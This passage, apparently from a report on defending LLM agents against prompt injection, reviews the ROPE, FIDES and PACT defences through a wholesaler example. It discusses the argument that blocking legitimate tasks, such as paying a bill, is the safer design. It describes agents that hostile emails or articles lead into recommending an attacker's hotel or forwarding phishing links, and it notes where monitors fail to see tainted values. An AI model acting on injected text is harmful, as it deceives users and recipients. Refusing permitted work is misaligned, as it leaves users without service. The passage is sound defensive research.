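Ma and colleagues examined all 51 attacks that succeeded against ROPE with a standard injection. In 23, the harm was in the agent's answer to the user, such as a recommendation for the attacker's hotel. In another 21, the agent sent harmful text to a legitimate recipient. For example, a user asked the agent to send a colleague a summary of an article, and the agent also sent the colleague a phishing link from the article. In the other seven, the user had let text that an attacker could write entirely determine a sensitive value.

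They reply that the damage is bounded because, for an argument with a source rule, an attacker can at most steer the agent towards another value from a permitted source. That limit is real, but it doesn't cover the body of an email. The wholesaler could protect the body with a template. If the message about the mugs has fixed wording with a gap for a date, a hostile email can't add false bank details to it.

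### Records that mix sources

Labels are reliable only if the system keeps them when it stores the data. The wholesaler's order database contains prices set by staff and delivery instructions typed by customers. If the software labels each order as a whole, it must either distrust the agreed price or trust the customer's instructions. ROPE labels individual fields if the tool's description separates them. Otherwise, it treats all of that tool's output as untrusted.

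The assistant can also contaminate a trusted record. Suppose it copies a new address for the Hotel Miramar from a stranger's email into the customer record. A week later, the address looks like company data and passes every check. ROPE allows a value into a trusted field only if it has passed a rule at least as strict as any rule that will later rely on that field. Records that start clean stay clean as long as every write follows this rule.

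The assistant's notes need the same treatment. A note based on Brandt's email should stay labelled as Brandt's when another employee's session retrieves it. In a controlled test, PACT stopped 80% of attacks instead of 100% when it no longer carried origins from one step to the next. Ordinary tasks went on as before, so nobody would have noticed the fault from the agent's work.

Adding such tracking to a finished product is harder. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a monitor which sees only tool inputs and outputs can't observe how the model turned untrusted text into an argument that looks trustworthy. ROPE avoids the problem by requiring an exact match, and FIDES by treating everything the model writes after reading untrusted text as untrusted. Both block some legitimate work. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust*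 (2026) recommends linking each source to the tool's arguments, the tool's output and whatever later uses that output. With a log of these links, the wholesaler could at least trace a false address back to the email it came from.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Costa and colleagues define a task as *data independent* if one sequence of tool calls and one final answer would solve it whatever the data turned out to be. If *A(d)* is the set of action sequences that solve the task when the data is *d*, at least one sequence must belong to all those sets:

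⋂ A(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every possible d

Variables add a little flexibility, because a program with a placeholder for Brandt's date works for any date. They don't help if Dana asks the assistant to deal with today's supplier mail. One email might need a corrected order, another a refund and a third no action, and the planner can't choose among these without access to the emails' contents.

Requests that leave the choice of action to outside content are also the riskiest. In the AutoDojo tests, attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time for these requests, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more specific kinds.

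ROPE lets the agent choose its next step and checks only the values in sensitive calls. This helps, but it also blocks legitimate calls when a value they need appears only in untrusted text. In one test, a user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill according to the instructions in the bill. The account number appeared only in the bill, so ROPE blocked the payment even though there was no attack. Of the 96 ordinary tasks that failed after ROPE blocked a call, 83 failed for this reason.

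Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) point out in *Influence Is Not Authority* that a user can authorise an action without supplying every detail. If someone asks an agent to pay Alice, the agent may have to look up her account number, but the lookup doesn't authorise it to pay someone else. They tested a type of guardrail that measures how strongly outside text influenced an action. When one necessary value came from a legitimate tool result instead of the user's request, the same action looked more like an attack in all 24 matched cases.

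Ma and colleagues reply that ROPE can't distinguish a real account number from an injected one if both would arrive in the same bill, so refusing is safer. They suggest making requests more specific and using content that the platform can certify. The wholesaler could keep its suppliers' account numbers in a register that only the finance team can edit, and use the invoice only for the amount.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest narrowing the assistant's job. The wholesaler could handle late deliveries, address changes and supplier invoices in separate workflows, each with its own tools and rules. Dana would lose the freedom to ask for anything in one sentence, but much of the support team's work is probably repetitive enough for separate workflows.

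### Which controls cover which threats?

| Control | Main threat | What it stops at the wholesaler | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary login for one task | Tool misuse | Changes to other orders or fields | A wrong date on this order |
| Separate reading and writing accounts | Tool misuse | Changes made during a search | Theft of anything the reading account can see |
| Sandbox | Tool misuse | Scripts that reach passwords or the network | False results from a script |
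| Closed outward channels | Prompt injection that aims at theft | Prices leaving through links, images or searches | False answers, notes and orders |
| Separate planner and reader | Prompt injection | An email that adds a step to the task | False values |
| Source rules for each argument | Prompt injection and data poisoning | A delivery address taken from an email or wiki page | False values from a permitted source |
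| Confidentiality labels | Tool misuse that discloses data | One hotel's prices in a message to another | Data with the wrong label |
| Origin labels on notes and documents | Data poisoning | A supplier's claim that passes for company policy | False claims that the supplier is entitled to make |
| Pinned tool versions | Tool misuse by a hostile supplier | A mail tool that changes after review | Faults in the version the company approved |

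The wholesaler can defend against all three threats by combining a separate planner and reader, source rules backed by origin labels, and a temporary login for each task. Separating the planner from the reader keeps Brandt's email from adding steps. The rules and labels prevent a planted note or wiki page from supplying an address, price or bank account. If either of these defenses fails, or if the model has a backdoor, the temporary login limits the damage to one field of one order and one message to the hotel.

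The company would also need to pin its tools and remove outside links and images from the assistant's replies. To guard against loss of service, it could cap the number of model and tool calls per task. Requests that don't fit a fixed workflow could go to an assistant that reads and drafts but can't change orders or send mail. Dana would make the changes herself. She could still enter a false date from Brandt, so someone should phone the factory to confirm the date for a large or urgent order.
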